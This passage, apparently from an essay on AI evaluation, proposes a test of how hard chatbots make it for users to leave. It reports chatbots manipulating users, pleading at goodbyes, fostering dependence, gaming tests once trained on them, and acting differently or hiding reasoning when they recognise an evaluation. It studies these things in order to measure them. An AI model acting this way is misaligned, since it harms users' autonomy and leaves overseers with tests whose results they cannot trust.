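*Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument about incentives and contains no experiment or forecast showing how likely the outcome is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises it for treating technology as the main cause of social change and considering only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and the conflict could slow or reverse the trend. China, for example, suddenly reversed the spread of an AI product when it closed companion services. But a government can close companion apps at little economic cost. Withdrawing AI from banks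 and factories while rivals kept theirs would be much harder, so the scenario remains a concern, though the criticism makes it less certain.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a more specific trap, a feedback loop in which chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and developers train new models on what people write next. When a chatbot repeats someone's opinion back to her, she may mistake it for independent confirmation.

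In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking measurements, which contain errors, and also consults the AI, which learns from all the users' beliefs. The AI trusts each user to degree λ₁, and each user trusts the AI to degree λ₂, where 1 means giving the other's belief its full stated weight and 0 means ignoring it. Users don't realise that the AI's answer already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again and again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will certainly fail to settle on the truth if

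(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and will certainly find it otherwise. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. The left side of the formula is how much a belief's weight grows each time it goes from the users to the AI and back. Above 1, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them.

Any user in this model can leave by ignoring the AI, and her own measurements will then lead her to the truth, but the others stay locked in. If trust is 0.12 in both directions, the left side is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, and it falls below 1 only when at least 31 of the 100 users ignore the AI. Even those who still trust it would then gradually recover. Users lose nothing by leaving, but they see no reason to leave because the AI seems to confirm what they believe.

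The model leaves out that people check facts, that AI systems have sources of knowledge besides their users, and that, as Qiu and colleagues admit, people tend to trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows. The theorem also doesn't show how far from the truth the group will end up.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority's opinions came from those people. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence entered the simulations, so some convergence was to be expected.

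Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of messages about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the heaviest users, the effects on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

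Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks without changing their beliefs. A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that do or don't learn from their users and measure how readily each group responds to new evidence.

### The value of being bound

Arrow and Fisher count irreversibility against an action, but they do not claim that people should avoid every irreversible action. An action's benefits may still outweigh its irreversibility, and some benefits depend on closing off alternatives.

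In the earlier example, Ruth could get the full 100 from the job even if she began with a trial. But her new employer might not train someone who may leave in three months, and neighbours might not bother to get to know her. If this reduced the good outcome from 100 to 50, the trial would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15, less than the average of 20 she would get by committing herself.

Promises work this way too. If Ruth promises her sister that she will look after their mother on Tuesdays, her sister can take a job that needs her on Tuesdays. A promise that Ruth could drop whenever something better came up would be useless to her sister. If Ruth breaks her promise, she ought to at least apologize and feel some guilt, and that doesn't mean anyone has manipulated her. A chatbot that encouraged her to keep her options open might make her unreliable. But a promise to a companion chatbot is different,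 because no person has arranged their life around it.

Societies also benefit from settling some questions. Few people would want every election to reconsider whether to bring back slavery, and many constitutions deliberately make basic rights hard to repeal. Any measure that counted every lost alternative as a harm would count abolition as one. Qiu and colleagues worry about false or harmful beliefs becoming permanent, and mention slavery as an example, but people who hold such beliefs often think they have settled the matter correctly.

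One safeguard is to make a decision hard to reverse without making it hard to question. Anyone can read the old defences of slavery and see why they fail, so the belief that slavery is wrong doesn't depend on hiding them. A chatbot that refused to discuss the other side of a moral question might protect a good conclusion today, but it would protect a mistaken one equally well.

People sometimes want help limiting their own options. Ruth might ask her chatbot not to talk to her after midnight, however much she pleads, because she has work in the morning. An evaluator who saw only the refusal at one o'clock would mistake it for an obstacle imposed by the company. A limit she could lift with one tap would probably not get her to bed, so a reasonable design would let her cancel it during the day, with effect from the following night.

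## Building an exit-cost evaluation

Companies and researchers already test whether chatbots manipulate people or encourage dependence. Hardly any of these tests involve a user who is trying to leave, but several could measure exit cost with modest changes.

### What existing evaluations measure

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 14 models 660 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, and had other AI models check the replies for six dark patterns. One of these was "user retention", which, despite its name, means trying to become the user's friend, especially by seeming more human than a chatbot is. On average, 77 per cent of the replies to the relevant prompts showed it, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B, both now old models. A friendly reply might make a chatbot harder to leave months later, or it might just be pleasant,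 and a test with one prompt and one reply can't show which.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in charge of their lives. In the tests of social boundaries, a simulated user asks the chatbot to take on a role such as boyfriend or financial adviser. The chatbot loses points if it agrees or fails to mention the danger of emotional dependence. The average score was 33 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7.

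Two of the other behaviours are closer to Ruth's situation. Models averaged 39 when a stressed user asked them to make an important life decision, and 33.5 when a user wanted help working something out without being told the answer. Both behaviours could affect whether people lose skills. However, these tests also end after one reply, which is too soon for a user to become dependent.

OpenAI's emotional reliance tests check whether ChatGPT breaks the company's policies on unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In the hardest version, a simulated user has a long conversation with the model and tries to draw out replies that violate them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 96.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied, compared with 98.9 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable, and saw no increase in violations when it tried Sol with real users.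 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

A compliance rate for single replies can make long conversations look safer than they are. If each reply had an independent 3.9 per cent chance of breaking the policy, more than half of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one breach. The real share is probably lower because breaches tend to cluster in the same conversations, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night will see many more replies than a test includes.

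*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for manipulation in multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, across 1,000 scenarios. An AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence appeared mainly in the later turns, so tests that stop after one reply probably miss much of both. The study also measured how well the simulated user kept its own judgement, which is similar to easy resistibility. But every conversation lasted exactly four turns, so the user couldn't leave early and the chatbot couldn't make it stay longer.

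Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards a particular policy, investment or food supplement. The researchers measured whether people changed their minds and whether they would then, for example, sign a petition or invest some of their bonus.

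None of these measures concerned leaving. In the investment study, the researchers even told participants that they could no longer change their final choice. Everyone later watched a video explaining the experiment and took a quiz on it. If the researchers had then asked people for their opinions again, they would have learned how easily people could undo the influence.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark comes closer than any other existing one to measuring exit, because it tests for engagement hooks in replies to messages based on real conversations. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8 per cent of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6 per cent. These rates also cover eight other faults, such as flattery. Under Huang and colleagues' design code, chatbots should also support users who want to limit their time, but they left this out of the benchmark because nobody can judge it from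 a single reply.

### A protocol in six steps

The protocol proposed below combines methods that researchers have so far used separately. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose what the user is leaving.** This could be a conversation, a subscription, a habit of relying on the system, or a belief. The choice determines how long the evaluation takes, since a conversation ends in seconds but a habit may take weeks to break.
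2. **Have users signal that they want out.** They could say goodnight, ask to talk only at weekends, ask how to move to another app, or say they are no longer sure about something the system told them.
3. **Record what happens next.** The evaluator measures how long the user takes to leave and how many more messages they send. The evaluator also notes any pressure to stay and any information the user needed but didn't get.
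4. **Compare the result with a neutral reply.** Users chosen at random get the same product with a plain goodbye or a direct answer. The difference between the two groups measures obstruction. For people who want to switch, the neutral version hands over their data on request, and the effort that remains is ordinary switching cost.
5. **Follow up after several weeks without the system.** Tests of skill, mood and contact with other people can reveal dependence. Some users will simply miss something they enjoyed, which is forgone benefit and shouldn't count against the system.
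6. **Disclose the influence and offer a free chance to reconsider.** This measures how easily people can undo a belief or a choice, which the time they take to say goodbye doesn't show.

Most of the conversations De Freitas and colleagues examined contained no goodbye, so an evaluator can't rely only on the signals people give spontaneously. Simulated users can say goodbye as often as the evaluator likes, which helps find rare behaviour. If a chatbot pleads in 2 per cent of its replies to goodbyes, an evaluator needs about 150 goodbyes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it plead at least once.

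But simulated users are a poor guide to how long real people would stay. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to give a simulator a real conversation and see whether it stops where the original user did. Simulated users can also change how the chatbot behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than with people. Evaluators could therefore use simulated users to look for suspicious replies, then measure the delay with human participants.

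The evaluation needs a definition of pressure that two people would apply in the same way to the same reply. The AI companions that Chen and Hiniker studied coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care and baited them into arguments. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, makes "Ease of Exit" a design requirement. Under this requirement, conversations must be able to end naturally, and the AI must not express jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave.

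An evaluator could count a reply as pressure if it gives the user a reason to stay that serves the chatbot or its maker rather than the user's purposes. This rule would count "You'll make me sad" but not "your file hasn't finished saving." If a user seems to be in danger, the evaluator should judge the reply by whether it helps, even if it prolongs the conversation.

The follow-up is the hardest step because an evaluator has to find out how much of the dependence the company could have avoided. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups for three months, then take the chatbots away for four weeks and test how well everyone makes decisions alone. These scores are invented:

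| Group | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70 |
| Chatbot that asks for the user's own view first | 67 |
| Ruth's chatbot | 58 |

Users of Ruth's chatbot scored 12 points lower than people who had no chatbot. At least 9 of those points were avoidable, because people who used the other chatbot didn't lose them. Whether the company should have prevented that loss depends on what users would have given up. If the other chatbot was so tiresome that most people hated it, Ruth's might still be the better product.

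Researchers would also have to report how many people dropped out because they couldn't face four weeks without their chatbot. Leaving them out of the results would make the most addictive product look easier to quit than it is.

The company may also replace the model before the follow-up ends. An evaluator could complete steps 2 to 4 in days, but the follow-up takes months. The lowest failure rate on Huang and colleagues' benchmark fell from 27.2 to 13.8 per cent between models released in April and September 2026. A company could run the follow-up continuously with a small group of consenting users, so that it had some results for each version.

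### What a flag or a pass would mean

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 per cent manipulate their users. The test flags 70 per cent of the manipulative systems and 15 per cent of the others. These rates are invented, but they are plausible for a fairly good test.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

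A flagged system has a 34 per cent chance of being manipulative (70 in 205), while a system that passes has about a 4 per cent chance (30 in 795). A flag justifies a closer look but not an accusation, since about two thirds of flagged systems are not manipulative. A pass is mildly reassuring, because it lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 4.

How much a test result reveals depends on how common manipulation is among products of that kind. If only 1 per cent of homework assistants were manipulative, a flagged assistant would have a less than 5 per cent chance of being manipulative. If half of all companion apps were manipulative, the chance would be 82 per cent for a flagged app and 26 per cent for one that passed. Ruth's friend therefore needs to know what kind of product the evaluator tested as well as the result.

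A second test can help. Suppose the 205 flagged systems are given another test that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag 49 of the 70 manipulative systems and about 20 of the 135 benign ones, so a system flagged twice would have a 71 per cent chance of being manipulative. But requiring both flags would miss more than half of the manipulative systems. In practice the tests' mistakes would also overlap. For example, a benign companion whose users are very fond of it might be flagged by both.

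To estimate the error rates, an evaluator needs systems known to manipulate people. Researchers can make these by changing a model's instructions. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. On the 10-point scales, its scores rose by 0.70 for creating dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03.

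An evaluator could run the exit test on many such pairs and count how often it flagged the right one. That count would probably overstate the test's accuracy, because a model instructed to manipulate may be easier to spot than one that learned to from training on engagement. Some models also make poor test cases. For example, similar instructions had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

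### Training to pass

Premise 4 is that exit cost stays informative once developers build systems to pass the test. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on such tests. Kran and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to train dark patterns out of models, while Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not optimise for scores on theirs.

A company that trains its chatbot to stop pleading with users who want to leave has removed a nuisance, which is a success if the test is meant to enforce a duty to keep exit easy. But the test then provides weaker evidence about manipulation, because the score partly reflects that training.

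Suppose the maker of Ruth's chatbot rewards it for the time users spend with it, then adds a penalty for any delay after a goodbye. The chatbot learns to say goodnight politely. But it can still earn the reward for time, so it learns to agree with Ruth more, take over more of her decisions and mention each evening something they could discuss tomorrow. These invented figures show how its score could improve while Ruth's position gets worse:

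| | Before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay at each goodbye | 60 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Evenings a week spent with the chatbot | 4 | 6 |
| People she asks for advice in a month | 5 | 2 |

If many companies did this, the test might flag only 20 per cent of manipulative systems instead of 70. It would probably flag fewer benign systems too, perhaps 5 per cent. The chance that a flagged system was manipulative would hardly change, falling from 34 per cent to 31. But the chance that a system that passed was manipulative would rise from 4 per cent to nearly 9, almost the same as before the test.

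Keeping some tests secret helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues published their 969 opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the lowest failure rates on both sets, failing 20.1 and 24.0 per cent of the checks on the hidden conversations. Their good results therefore didn't come only from learning the published messages.

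Keeping some test conversations secret doesn't stop a model from shifting to behaviour that nobody checks, however, because the secret conversations tested for the same faults as the published ones. A good overall score can also hide a fault that has become worse. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower overall failure rate than Claude Opus 4.7, but its failure rate for disclosing that it is an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points. Nothing suggests that anyone was gaming the benchmark, but the example is a good reason to publish separate results for goodbyes, cancellation and dependence instead of one exit score.

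The follow-up, which checks whether people do well after a month without the chatbot, is much harder to game. A company can quickly train a chatbot to say goodbye nicely, but the most reliable way to pass the follow-up is to make a product that leaves people able to do well without it. The company could still cheat by recruiting participants who have plenty of friends, so someone outside the company should choose them. Premise 4 is therefore weak when applied to what a system says as users leave, but considerably stronger when applied to what happens to them afterwards.

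### Behaving well because it is a test

A model may also do well because it recognises the test, even if nobody trained it to pass. An exit test could be easy to recognise. If the tester opens a new account, exchanges four messages about nothing in particular and then announces that they are logging off, the conversation won't look much like one with Ruth.

Good evidence shows that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. OpenAI says this awareness limits what its tests reveal about GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

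The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested. In one, this changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So if a model remarks that it is probably in a test, an evaluator shouldn't assume that its polite goodbye is fake.

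The harder problem is a model that recognises the test and doesn't mention it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It describes one workaround. Researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

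Evaluators without that access can make the test more realistic by taking a real conversation from a user who agrees to share it, replaying it up to the goodbye, and letting the model write the next reply. They can also compare test results with what happens to consenting users. If a chatbot pleads in 2 per cent of scripted goodbyes but in 20 per cent of real ones, the test is understating the problem. The chatbot may have recognised the test, or it may plead only with long-term users. Replaying long conversations would help to show which, since a chatbot that pleads only with long-term users should plead in those replays too.

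### Tests of intent, method and outcome

The three main alternatives to measuring exit cost are evaluating a system's goals, its tactics, and the outcomes for the people it talks to.

Tests of intent can catch attempts that fail, which is useful before a product is released. Yue and colleagues cite work in which Matthew Kowal and colleagues look for manipulative intent when models try to persuade others on harmful topics. Yue and colleagues' judge reads each model's reasoning as well as its replies. Reading the reasoning works only if it reveals the model's intention. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and less likely to put anything incriminating there.

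Tests of method look for tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency. They are easy to run and can catch a lie in a single message, which an exit test can't. But counting tactics doesn't measure how much influence a system has. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, 30.3 per cent of its replies about public policy contained them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing opinions on policy. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change their minds.

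That doesn't make the tactics acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their judgement. An exit-cost evaluation would miss that wrong if the user ignored the manipulation and left.

Tests of outcomes measure what people come to believe or do, but they can't easily separate manipulation from good advice, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The results may also not transfer from one place to another. People in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

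The table shows roughly which test would flag which behaviour. The last row is a harmless case that no test should flag.

| Case | Intent | Method | Outcome | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping chatbot lies once about a price | If its reasoning reveals it | Yes | Yes | Only after disclosure |
| A chatbot secretly slants its answers | If its reasoning reveals it | Often not | Yes | Only after disclosure |
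| A companion pleads at every goodbye | If its reasoning reveals it | Yes | If someone times the delay | Yes |
| A user loses the habit of deciding alone | Probably not | Sometimes | If someone tests for it | Yes, at the follow-up |
| A good argument changes a user's mind | No | No | Yes, wrongly | No |

The exit test overlaps with its rivals. Looking for pressure in a reply tests method, while timing the delay and following up with users test outcomes. The exit test specifies which outcomes to measure. An evaluator who measures exit cost instead of beliefs can check whether Ruth is still able to change her mind about the job, and leave it to her to decide whether her new opinion is an improvement.

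Which test to use first depends on the product. A shopping assistant may talk to each customer only once, so an evaluator should look for lies and hidden sponsorship before testing how it handles goodbyes. For a companion that people talk to every night, the evaluator can start with goodbyes, which take little effort to test, and the follow-up is worth the extra work if the app has many users. An evaluator who suspects a hidden slant should use the disclosure test first, because users of either product have no reason to leave over a slant they haven't noticed.

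### Designing systems that help people leave

Some researchers go beyond measuring exit cost and aim to build AI systems that make their users more able to leave. Ordinary safeguards, such as time limits and warnings, are meant to help people use a system better. A system built for exit would gradually make itself less necessary by automating less, personalising less and offering less companionship. Ruth's chatbot might draft her difficult emails in the first month, comment on drafts she writes herself in the second, and by the fourth suggest that she phone her sister instead.

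This research assumes that users are already dependent in a way that harms them, and deliberately sets aside healthier kinds of dependence. That assumption is sensible for exploring a neglected design, but it would be a bad default for products in general. A blind man who uses an AI system to read his post gains nothing if it reads him a little less each month. Users should therefore choose whether the help fades, and be able to change their choice later.

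A company might also worry that it would be training its customers to stop paying. Driving schools have the same problem, but they stay in business because people pay to learn to drive alone and then recommend the school to their friends. This would be harder for a companion app that got most of its income from people who stay for years.

Designers would also have to avoid rewarding departures alone, because a chatbot could earn that reward by being rude, or by persuading people to quit something that was doing them good. Suppose 80 per cent of one chatbot's users leave within a month because it insults them. Only 20 per cent of another chatbot's users leave in that time, but nine in ten of those who try to leave succeed, and they are doing well three months later. A reward for departures alone would favour the first chatbot, even though the second is better.
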